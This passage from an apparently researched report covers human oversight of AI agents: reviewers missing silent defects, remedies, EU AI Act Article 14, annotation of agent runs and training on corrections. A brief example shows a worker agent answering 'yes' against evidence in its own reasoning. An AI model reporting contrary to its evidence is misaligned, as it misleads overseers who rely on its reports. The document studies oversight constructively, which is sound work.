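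Each step is plausible, but the evidence that people who oversee agents lose skill is limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite users' own reports, research on other kinds of automation, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help differs from supervising an agent, and a change in brain activity during a task doesn't measure lasting decline. In interviews before the programming experiment, one person did say that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

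One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and the user has to follow a whole plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. These differences weaken the analogy but don't show that people will fail to adapt.

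Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, but don't think these will solve the problem, because a person needs judgment to use an explanation and a wrong explanation can mislead. Evidence from the improved displays of finished runs, which left reviewers more confident but hardly more accurate, supports their view.

A more radical objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require, and that even a very good agent will serve users whose needs conflict. Their answer holds for now, since current agents still make errors that operators have to catch.

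To settle whether skills erode, researchers would need to follow the same people for months or years and test them without an agent. In the programming experiment, participants who often delegated long tasks to AI were neither better nor worse at resolving silent defects. This is some evidence against a very large loss of skill, but a study of 36 people could easily have missed a moderate one.

### When is a light check enough?

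Checking lightly can also be a sensible choice. Several people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked important work closely and let low-stakes work through. One participant in the experiment made less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". The researchers write that effective oversight should not require constant vigilance, because exhaustive review would defeat the purpose of delegating.

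The rule for approval prompts applies here too. Suppose a thorough check takes five minutes longer than a light one and catches an additional half of the faulty results. If q is the share of results that are faulty and L is the cost of a missed fault in minutes, the thorough check is worthwhile when

q × 0.5 × L > 5.

L must exceed 200 minutes if 5% of results are faulty, and 1,000 minutes (almost 17 hours) if only 1% are. Under these assumptions, a programmer can reasonably glance at a throwaway script and move on, but it would be unreasonable to check a billing system that lightly if undoing months of wrong invoices would take a week.

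Choosing a light check is reasonable only if people know roughly how often the agent is wrong and how much their check would catch. Unnoticed defects distort both estimates, because a reviewer who misses one counts the work as a success for the agent and the check as adequate. Someone who knowingly chose a light check should also have been unsure of the result, yet reviewers were highly confident in most cases where they missed a defect. Some interviewees offloaded work deliberately, but others realized only later that they had stopped paying attention.

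The calculation also leaves out the value of practice. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, every skipped check saves a few minutes but makes the next difficult check a little less likely to succeed. That harm is hard to estimate and may fall on an employer or a future colleague, so individuals have little reason to consider it.

### Which remedies fit the problem?

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies drawn from research on automation and human-computer interaction. The programming experiment tested none of them directly, but its results indicate which failures each remedy could address.

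Reviewers can record their own judgment before seeing the agent's answer, so that the answer can't anchor them. This is simple for a yes-or-no decision such as a diagnosis, but a programmer who wrote the whole function first would have no use for the agent. A quicker version is to read the requirements and write down a few awkward cases with their correct results before opening the code. For the billing task, it would be enough to write that a charge and an equal refund add up to zero. This targets the 29 misses in which nobody tested a specific risk, but it can't help a reviewer who doesn't think of the right case. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

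An employer can insert known faults into an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. The employer then knows when the reviewer has missed a fault, which is rarely the case with real silent defects, and can respond with feedback, a break or training. Participants improved after seeing their first-round results, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

The resulting scores can mislead. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a hit rate of 60%, but the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points. The choice of errors matters even more. Participants resolved one silent defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time, so an employer who plants easy errors will overestimate how alert reviewers are. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could turn into a performance target. Somebody must also remove every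 planted error before the work is used.

Rotation and breaks suit long, uneventful watching, where vigilance fades. They would probably have done little for the programmers, who worked on each task for only several minutes and did better in the second round than in the first. If fatigue had been the main cause of their misses, they should have done worse in the second round. Rotation may also keep people in practice if they alternate between working with an agent and doing the same kind of work without one.

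A second reviewer is a more direct safeguard. Two participants working separately on each task would have resolved about 59% of the silent defects between them, compared with 39% for one participant alone. This estimate uses the published rate for each task and assumes that the two don't influence each other. But on the class-times task, where 11 of 12 participants failed, both reviewers would still miss the defect 84% of the time.

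The differences between beginners and advanced programmers suggest teaching people the work itself and the faults its requirements make likely. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular exercises without AI and training people to notice their own lapses. A general warning looks less promising, because the researchers had already told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

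### Eight tutors over three months

Experiments of an hour or two can't show what happens when checking an AI becomes part of someone's job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behavior. The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive. One tutor called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because helping students was the part of the job that mattered to them.

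In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. They also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier feedback.

The filter and the sharing page were the most popular changes. Tutors used the filter to choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page replaced private channels where they had been passing around anonymized chats. All but one tutor reported feeling more competent after the changes, and none reported feeling less competent.

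The researchers trace the remaining problems to how the university had organized the work. Tutors still could not tell whether their feedback made a difference, because their feedback had changed the assistant only once. More frequent updates could help, but a better interface can't show an effect that the feedback hasn't had. Many tutors also felt cut off from the students, who were anonymous and could not reply to their messages.

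The most serious gap was the lack of an agreed standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had called the same thing a problem in one chat but not in another. An interface can display a standard or show where tutors disagree, but somebody with authority over the course has to decide what the assistant should do. Until then, nobody can say whether a tutor has missed an error, because nobody has settled what counts as one.

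The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and their other work grew heavier toward the end of the term. Faas and colleagues measured how the tutors experienced the job, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Their study therefore gives reasons why people may stop caring about oversight work, but it doesn't show how much less accurate their checking becomes when they do.

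### What Article 14 asks

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too heavily. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency, understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

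The clause on automation bias requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but not to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether that is enough. The duty falls on the provider that builds the system, while many causes of automation bias, such as how work is arranged, arise in the organization that uses it. Article 26 requires that organization to assign competent people to oversight, but the duty to enable awareness of automation bias doesn't apply to it. Enforcement will be difficult too, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

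The programming experiment illustrates their concern, because its participants knew that the checks were incomplete and still missed 61% of the silent defects. If an on-screen warning satisfied the awareness clause, a provider could comply without reducing over-trust much. The broader duty to make oversight effective could require more. Article 14 already goes further for some biometric identification systems, generally requiring two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

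As of December 2026, the requirements of Article 14 do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. An agent that screens job applicants would fall under the 2027 date, while many everyday coding agents may not count as high-risk.

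Technical standards will supply much of the detail, and most are still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers have to consider what changes people's behavior.

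## How are runs annotated, and do annotators agree?

An annotation is a person's label, comment, ranking or correction attached to a run or to one of its steps. Developers rely on annotations to diagnose, repair and retrain agents, to test monitors, and to train new models. But people who read the same run often blame different steps for its faults.

### What an operator can attach to a run

The aquarium task, in which an agent guessed a ticket price and so reported the wrong saving, can illustrate the options.

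| Annotation | In the aquarium run | Work for the operator | What a trainer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole run | "Wrong answer" | Check the result | Whether the run succeeded, but not why |
| Label on each step | "Find ticket prices: wrong" | Read and judge every step | Which steps were good and which were bad |
| First step that went wrong | The step with the guessed price | Find the errors and decide which one mattered | Where the run went off course |
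| Comment | "This price is a guess" | Write a sentence or two | The reason, in a form that is hard to count |
| Ranking of two runs | "The run that admits the guess is better" | Read both runs | Which run is better, but not whether either is good |
| Corrected action | "Open the official price list" | Know what the agent should have done | What to do instead |

Annotating more than a run's result takes a long time, mostly because someone has to read the run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Three experts spent 84.3 hours finding the step that caused each failure, or about 27 minutes per run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of agent team, but its experts judged every step and wrote down the reason and the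 ideal action for each faulty one. They averaged 24 minutes per run. The comparison is rough because the Who&When hours may include time spent discussing hard cases, but explaining and correcting the faulty steps seems to add little work once someone has read the run.

Verification can take longer than labeling. In *TRAIL* (2025), annotators took 30 to 40 minutes to mark the errors in a run, and four rounds of checking raised the total to almost two hours.

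A structured form can make comments easier to compare. *Fine-MFA* (2026) has annotators identify where an error began, its type, the records that prove it and its effect on later steps. In its example, an agent misreads a grade, and the annotator cites both the grade on the screen and the one the agent wrote down.

### IBM's Agent Trajectory Explorer

*Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a web application from IBM Research for people who develop and study agents. The developer gives it a folder of logs and a formatting plug-in, a short program that converts the logs into the tool's standard layout. If the folder mixes several formats, the tool uses the "type" field in each file to pick the matching plug-in.

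The tool displays a run as a sequence of turns, each with a thought, an action and an observation (the result of the action). A raw mode instead shows the text the model worked from. The annotator can mark any thought or action as positive or negative. If an agent opens the right page for a bad reason, the annotator could mark the action as positive and the thought as negative.

The annotator has no way to explain a mark, though Desmond and colleagues planned to add comments and let people rewrite the agent's thoughts and actions. They also acknowledge that a straight sequence of turns doesn't suit every agent, because when one agent delegates work to others, a single turn may contain a whole run.

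### Annotrace

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from University College London that handles such nested runs. The tool reads six log formats and recognizes each by a unique marker. It then converts the run into a list of steps and records, for each one, who acted, the kind of step and how deeply it was nested.

When a coordinating agent asks a worker a question, Annotrace indents the worker's steps, such as searches, beneath the coordinator's. If the log stores all the worker's activity as one block of text, Annotrace uses the tags in the text to split it into cycles of thinking, action and response. It leaves a step unselected if that step contains smaller ones, so the annotator doesn't label the same work twice.

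The annotator writes the questions and the possible answers, and can limit a question to certain kinds of step or have it appear only after a particular answer. For example, "What went wrong?" might appear only after the annotator rates an error "Critical". A language model can also draft the questions from ten random runs, and the annotator can edit the draft before using it. When Huang and colleagues wanted to know which step had caused a wrong answer, a model drafted the question "Was this step correct?" with the answers "Yes", "No" and "Irrelevant", and a rule to choose "No" only for a clear mistake.

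The model can then suggest labels by answering the same questions about a run. Annotrace records whether each answer came from a person or the model. A suggestion never overwrites a person's answer. If an annotator edits a suggestion, it counts as the annotator's answer.

Researchers had divided 40 runs by hand into 235 units, and Annotrace reproduced every unit when it was later tested on those runs. Two models used Annotrace to label six runs and agreed on 91% of 22 answers. Neither result shows whether Annotrace makes human annotators faster or more consistent.

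### A right answer reached by faulty steps

A verdict on the whole run can leave out errors in individual steps, as one of Huang and colleagues' examples shows. A coordinating agent asks a worker to name notable American character actors. The worker searches four times and answers "Charlie Chaplin". The coordinator asks again, and after four more searches the worker answers "Marlon Brando". The coordinator then asks who owns KWPW, and another worker finds the name Bill McCutcheon. When the coordinator asks whether McCutcheon is an actor, the worker describes a software engineer in its reasoning but answers "yes". The final answer, Bill McCutcheon, is correct.

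A verdict of "correct" omits eight wasted searches and a failed check. The failed check is more serious, because a worker that answers "yes" against its own evidence could approve a wrong name next time. Even a label on the worker's reply could miss this, because the fault occurs within one cycle of its reasoning.

Successful runs often contain wrong steps. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or harmful. In successful runs, 14.0% of steps were wrong on HotpotQA, the question set that the McCutcheon run came from, and 3.8% were wrong on a set of tool-calling tasks. In failed runs, between 25.5% and 64.3% of steps were correct, depending on the tasks. Fan and colleagues also counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier error that the agent had not yet corrected, so one mistake could account for several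 wrong steps.

### Cohen's kappa

Step labels are useful only if another careful reader would give similar ones. The simplest measure is the share of steps on which two annotators agree, but this looks high whenever errors are rare. Suppose two annotators read a run of 100 steps and each marks ten as errors, six of them the same. They agree on 92% of the steps, although they both marked only six of the 14 steps that at least one of them considered an error.

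| | Second annotator: error | Second annotator: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: error | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First annotator: no error | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 92 steps, but 86 of those are steps that neither marked. If each had marked ten steps at random, they would still agree on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

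κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56,

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. The annotators agreed on 92% of the steps, but their agreement about errors was only moderate.

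Kappa depends on how common errors are. If each annotator had marked 50 steps and they had still disagreed about eight, kappa would be 0.84. Kappa may therefore differ between two datasets as much because of the runs as because of the annotators.

### Do people agree on where and why agents fail?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways that teams of agents fail, such as stopping too early or not checking the result. To develop it, six experts each spent more than 20 hours on a set of 150 runs. To test the definitions, annotators independently labeled three rounds of five runs and compared their answers. They spent about ten hours resolving differences, and their agreement (kappa) reached 0.88 in the final rounds. It was 0.79 on agent systems not used to develop the taxonomy.

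These figures are high, but they come from few runs and from people who had discussed their differences at length. New annotators with only the written definitions might agree less. MAST labels also record the types of failure in a run, which are easier to agree on than the exact step where a failure occurred.

The Who&When annotators had to name the step. They looked for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run:

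t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

Here τ is the original run, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run with step t corrected and everything after it adjusted to match, and Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The annotators couldn't observe the corrected run, so they had to imagine it.

Each run first went to one expert for labeling, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then checked each other's remaining work. This probably improved the labels, but the final consensus doesn't show how often the experts would have agreed without discussion.

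Later studies measured agreement before any discussion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, had experts label 220 failed runs. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators started from a failed software test and traced the error backward step by step. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three people label each of 486 failed runs in customer service and coding. For comparison, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports how well annotators agreed on whether an agent had completed its task.

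The table gives annotator agreement as kappa or a similar measure. Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, and Qi and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two annotators.

| Study | What annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether the run completed its task | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether each step was correct, neutral or harmful | 0.77 |
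| *CodeTracer* | Which step caused the failure | 0.73 |
| Chen and colleagues | Which agent was responsible | 0.72 |
| Chen and colleagues | Which step was decisive | 0.64 |
| Qi and colleagues | Which step was decisive, customer service | 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues | Which step was decisive, coding | 0.67 |
| Qi and colleagues | Which steps contained any error | 0.54 |
| Qi and colleagues | What the decisive error contradicted | 0.41 and 0.38 |

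Annotators usually agreed well on the outcome and fairly well on the decisive step, at least when the runs were short or had clear rules. In Qi and colleagues' study, customer service runs averaged 29 steps and coding runs averaged 120. Annotators agreed least on what the decisive error had contradicted, such as the user's instructions or an earlier tool result. Similarly, in *ATBench* (2026), a study of unsafe runs, the three annotators matched the official label for how the agent had failed in 60% to 72% of cases, compared with about 85% for the source of the risk and for the harm.

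The agreement figure of 0.67 for coding runs is too high. Qi and colleagues began with 110 coding runs and dropped 24 because no two annotators had chosen the same step. In the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Including the dropped runs as zero agreement lowers this to about 52%.

Annotators may agree on which step caused a failure and still be wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares labels with the agent's measured chance of success at different points in a run. If a step caused the failure, that chance should drop there. But most labels from a careful human reader, and most from language models, fell where the chance had already dropped or didn't change. The study had only one human annotator, so others might do better.

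### Is disagreement noise or a real difference?

In and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is legitimate. Three experts independently marked the faulty steps in their 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. One explanation is that experts expect different strategies. An expert who thinks the agent should have searched the web first will fault it for starting with code, while another will accept either approach. In and colleagues therefore keep every expert's label and rank the steps by how many experts marked them, so that a developer can start with the clearest faults.

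Experts can also disagree because they follow different rules about responsibility. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a fact-checking agent lets it through two steps later. Under the Who&When rule, the invention is the decisive error because it came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until then. A developer may want to repair both agents, but a dataset with one label per run can record only one of them.

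Some disagreements arise because annotators lack information about the run. Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of its cases can't be settled reliably from such logs. An annotation tool should therefore show the inputs to each step, or annotators will have to guess whether an agent ignored an instruction or never received it.

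Other disagreements are mistakes, not differences of perspective. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found labels in TRAIL whose written reasons contradicted the text the annotator had marked.

The percentages reported by In and colleagues don't show whether the experts really disagreed about a step or some of them overlooked it. Researchers could test this directly when only one expert marks a step, by showing the other two the step and the first expert's reason. If they accept the reason, they had probably missed the error, and if they defend the agent's choice, the disagreement is real. The experts also received no guidance on what counted as a good strategy, which let real differences show but probably lowered agreement. A team with a particular product would do better to settle such questions in written rules and record the remaining disagreements.

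### Do suggested labels bias the annotator?

Agreement can also be artificially high. In the studies by Qi and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, annotators saw labels from three language models before making their final decisions. If several people lean toward the same suggestion, they will agree more often whether or not it is right.

Both teams argue that their annotators stayed independent, citing how often the final labels differed from the models'. Fan and colleagues' labels matched each model's 67% to 72% of the time, and Qi and colleagues' matched 31% to 77% of the time. These differences rule out wholesale copying, but not a weaker influence. Measuring that influence requires a comparison group that labels the same material without the models' suggestions.

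Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran such an experiment with 410 crowd workers, who labeled themes in conversations about health and local issues. In the main test, on conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines, the labels chosen by a majority of unassisted workers overlapped 40% with GPT-4's suggestions. When workers saw the suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. These workers felt more confident but were no faster, although they also had to spend time rating the suggestions.

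The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who tests a monitor on labels it helped produce would overestimate it in the same way.

The themes were subjective, and the crowd workers were not specialists. An expert who can check a suggestion against a log might be less swayed by it. But choosing a decisive step among several plausible ones also takes a lot of judgment, so some bias seems likely.

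Annotrace can record whether an answer came from a model or a person, but not whether a model's suggestion swayed the person. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labeling, addressed this by showing annotators the model's label only after they had made a first judgment. This keeps an independent answer on record and still lets annotators use the model's label to catch something they missed.

Using models to save annotators' effort makes it harder to get independent human judgments. *Counsel* (2026) asks people to assess errors that a model has already flagged, which still takes 20 to 30 minutes per run and gives them less reason to look for errors the model missed. *ReCast* (2026) had three models label 1,496 failed runs and sent people only the 384 without a majority label. Nobody manually reviewed the other 1,112 to label them, so any mistake that two of the models shared would have become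 the official label. A team that uses model suggestions can check for missed errors and shared mistakes by having people label a random sample of runs without seeing the suggestions.

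## How do annotations and interventions change the model?

An operator's correction fixes only one run unless the model reads it as text in later runs or is trained on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. There are several ways to train a model on a correction, and each uses different parts of the correction.

A simplified aquarium run with eight steps can illustrate them.

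| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the aquarium |
| 2 | Opens a ticket page |
| 3 | Notes the adult price |
| 4 | Notes the price of the annual passes |
| 5 | Finds no price for the five-year-old and estimates one |
| 6 | Adds up the cost of four visits |
| 7 | Compares it with the passes |
| 8 | Reports the saving |

The operator rejects step 5 and has the agent open the official price list instead.

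### Feedback that leaves the weights alone

The operator may not need to train the model. They can add "never estimate a price" to the agent's standing instructions, store a preference for official websites, or set a permission rule that blocks other sites. The model reads the instruction and the preference at the start of the next run, and the harness enforces the rule. The weights stay the same, so if someone deletes the instruction, the agent may go back to estimating prices.

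Feedback stored as instructions takes effect immediately, and the operator can read it and undo it. It also suits personal choices. One family may want the saving calculated with weekend prices, but that is no reason to change a model that many other people use. But stored instructions help only the people who have them, so training makes more sense for a fault that would affect many users, such as inventing a missing number.

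### Imitating the corrected step

The most direct route into the weights is to train the model to do what the operator did. The training example pairs s₅, everything the model had received before step 5, with the operator's replacement, a*. Training reduces the loss

L = −log π(a* | s₅),

where π(a* | s₅) is the probability that the model gives the replacement in that situation. If the model has a 10% chance of opening the price list, the loss is 2.3. At 90%, it is 0.1.

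*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes this route for an agent that operates phone apps. Annotators replay failed runs, find the first key error, and supply the right action with a short reason. They correct only this error because a wrong tap leads to the wrong page, and most later mistakes follow from it. In the aquarium run, they would correct step 5 and ignore the wrong total in step 6. The finished agent completed 72.0% of tasks on a 100-task test in real apps. This score doesn't show how much the corrections contributed, because they were one of four data sources in the first training stage and two more stages followed.

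Recordings of people at work contain their actions but not the reasoning text that an agent is supposed to write. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a way to generate that text afterwards without changing the recorded actions, and to reject text that doesn't match them. The recordings can then be used for training, but the model learns to write reasons the person may never have had. A developer who wants people's real reasons has to collect them while they work.

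### Why corrections should come from the agent's own runs

A developer could instead record experts doing the whole task well. But experts who know the aquarium's website would go straight to the price list, so their recordings would not show what to do on a page where the price is missing. A model trained only on those recordings has no example to follow once it strays, and its next action may take it further off course.

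Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making an error at each step. If it always recovers immediately, an eight-step run contains 0.4 wrong steps on average and an 80-step run contains 4. If every step after the first error is also wrong, the average for a run of T steps is

(1 − 0.95) + (1 − 0.95²) + … + (1 − 0.95ᵀ),

which is 1.6 for eight steps and 61 for 80.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a 2011 algorithm that addresses this problem by asking the expert what to do in situations the model reaches. The current model attempts some tasks, with the expert taking some of the steps. At every step, even when the model acts, the expert gives the action it would take. The model trains on these answers and all earlier ones, and the cycle repeats with the expert taking fewer steps. In the aquarium example, the agent would itself reach the page without a child's price, and the expert's answer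 there would become a training example.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small coding agents this way, using a larger model as the expert. It tested the agents on 466 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified.

| Training method | Smaller agent | Larger agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitate the expert's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
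| Agent acts alone, expert guides each token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The method in the third row also trains on situations the agent reaches, but for the smaller agent it barely improved on plain imitation. Part of DAgger's advantage therefore probably comes from having the expert take some of the steps during data collection. Li and colleagues argue that a weak agent acting alone often fails early, so the expert ends up commenting on runs that are unlikely to recover.

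Their expert could answer at every step of every run, which no human operator could do. *UniIntervene++* (2026) explains that in HG-DAgger, a version for human supervisors, the person watches and decides when to take over. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning robot that folds clothes, gives human corrections the most weight in training. It reduces the weight of the robot's own actions to zero over the five seconds before each takeover, so that the robot doesn't learn the behavior that led to the failure. For a software agent, it is harder to know how many steps before a takeover to discount. Step 2 of the aquarium run may have been a mistake if the agent opened an unofficial site, but the adult price in step 3 may still be right.

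DAgger has mathematical guarantees, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that these depend on assumptions and don't ensure good results from limited data. Corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. Accuracy is hard to guarantee when annotators disagree about which step went wrong.

### How much of a corrected run to train on

The developer also has to decide which parts of the corrected run the model should imitate. These could include the agent's own steps 1 to 4, the replacement for step 5, and whatever the agent does next.

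Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested these options on mathematics problems in *InT*. The model, not a person, wrote the corrections. It compared its failed solution with a reference solution, found the first mistake, and wrote a replacement for that one step. The researchers then trained the model on different parts of the corrected solutions and counted how many of 235 problems it could solve at least once.

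| Part of the corrected solution used for training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Steps before the error, plus the correction | 202 |
| Correction only | 162 |
| Steps before the error, the correction and the rest of the solution | 111 |

The researchers used only corrections that had led to at least one right answer in 32 attempts. Without this filter, the best option solved 196 problems.

They suggest that a model trained on the correction alone may begin the problem differently and never reach the point where the correction applies. They also suspect that imitating the rest of the solution discourages the model from exploring other ways to finish. For the aquarium run, this would mean training on steps 1 to 4 and the opening of the price list, then leaving the calculation to the model.

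This advice may not carry over to corrections from people. The model's corrections were usually under 200 tokens long, while its full attempts averaged nearly 7,000, so almost all the training text was typical of the model. Models that first imitated reference solutions from people or a stronger model did much worse. They averaged 20.8% across five sets of problems after further training with rewards, compared with 33.7% for the model trained on its own corrections and then given the same further training. The untrained model averaged 21.2%. An operator's brief correction is probably closer to the model's own corrections than a complete human solution is, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

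When the Xiaomi phone agent trains on a corrected example, it receives the steps before the error only as context and doesn't learn to imitate them. This was the weaker choice in the mathematics study, but the phone agent also trains on more than a million ordinary steps, which may teach it how to reach the situations where its corrections apply.

### Preferences between runs

An operator who can't say what the agent should have done may still know which of two runs is better. Suppose they prefer run A, in which the agent admits that it couldn't find the child's price, to run B, in which it guesses. A developer can collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, which gives each run a score R. The model learns to predict people's choices using

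P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B)).

If R(A) is 1.2 and R(B) is 0.2, the predicted chance that the operator prefers A is 73%. If the gap widens to 3, the chance rises to 95%. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the chance unchanged, so a high score doesn't mean a run is good in absolute terms.

The developer then trains the agent to earn high rewards without drifting too far from the original model, π₀. The goal is to maximize

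E[R(run)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[R(run)] is the agent's average reward, KL measures how far its behavior has moved from the original model's, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The penalty is useful because the reward model learned from a limited range of runs, and its scores may be meaningless for very different ones.

The best possible agent under this formula gives each run a probability proportional to

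π₀(run) × exp(R(run) / λ).

Suppose the original model guesses in 80% of runs and admits the gap in the other 20%, and the reward for admitting it is 1 point higher. The trained agent would admit the gap in 40% of runs if λ is 1, in 65% if λ is 0.5, and in 97% if λ is 0.2. The same preferences can produce a modest change or an almost complete one, depending on the λ that the developer chooses.

### Learning preferences from takeovers

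An operator who takes over from an agent can express a preference without being asked for one, by rejecting one action and performing another in the same situation. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these preferences to train robot arms. The operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds, and takes over if the path looks wrong. While the operator steers, the model keeps proposing a new path every half second, but the robot doesn't follow it. The system pairs each rejected path with the movement the robot actually made from the same position.

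There is no separate reward model. Training reduces

L = −log sigmoid(k × [ℓ(rejected) − ℓ(corrected)]),

where ℓ is the model's imitation loss for a movement and k controls how sharply the formula separates the two. This is the preference formula from above with −kℓ in place of the reward. The robot also continues to imitate its original demonstrations, so that it doesn't forget them.

With five correction episodes per condition, one type of robot model succeeded in 70.3% of attempts, compared with 44.0% when trained with HG-DAgger, which only imitates corrections. For a second type of model, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. The conditions differed in interface as well as training, since the HG-DAgger operators had no preview and often stepped in later. Jiang and colleagues separated these effects in a further test of the first type of model on four tasks. The averages below are calculated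 from their published rates, and each covers 100 attempts.

| When operators took over | Imitating corrections | Learning preferences |
|---|---|---|
| As errors occurred or looked likely, without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| Before expected errors, with the preview | 40% | 54% |
| Some episodes of each kind | 52% | 12% |

Learning from preferences helped only when all the corrections came from operators with the preview. When some came from operators without it, preference learning did worse than before on every task, for reasons that remain unclear, while plain imitation came close to the best result. The choice of training method therefore depends on how a team's operators intervene. Robots trained on late corrections also made about ten times as many unnecessary recovery movements, probably because a larger share of their training data showed recovery from errors.

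### Credit for individual steps

Credit assignment means deciding which steps of a run deserve credit or blame for its result.

In a common training method called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times and each attempt gets the credit

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, μ is the average across the attempts and σ is their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so a failed attempt gets −0.58. Training applies that number to all eight steps, and so discourages looking up the adult price as much as guessing the child's. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

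A process reward model scores each step separately. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, add these scores to the credit for the whole run:

A(step) = A(run) + 0.5 × (r − μᵣ) / σᵣ,

where r is the step's score, and μᵣ and σᵣ are the average and standard deviation of the scores for all steps in all attempts. Suppose a good step scores 1 and a bad one 0, and 80% of the steps are good.

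| Steps | One verdict on the run | With step scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| 5 | −0.58 | −1.58 |
| 6 to 8, if scored as good | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| 6 to 8, if scored as bad | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The guess now gets almost five times as much blame as the steps before it. The last two rows depend on the labeling rule, because the arithmetic in steps 6 and 7 is correct but uses the guessed price. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether these steps are wrong.

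In 2023, OpenAI researchers used labels on individual steps to train models that check mathematics. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Shepherd*, applied the method to phone agents. People labeled 52,000 actions according to whether they helped or hindered the task, and the researchers used the labels to train a process reward model. On 116 tasks, the agent's success rate was 32.8% before training, 37.0% after training with rewards for whole runs, and 40.5% after training with step rewards. Step rewards beat whole-run rewards by only about four tasks.

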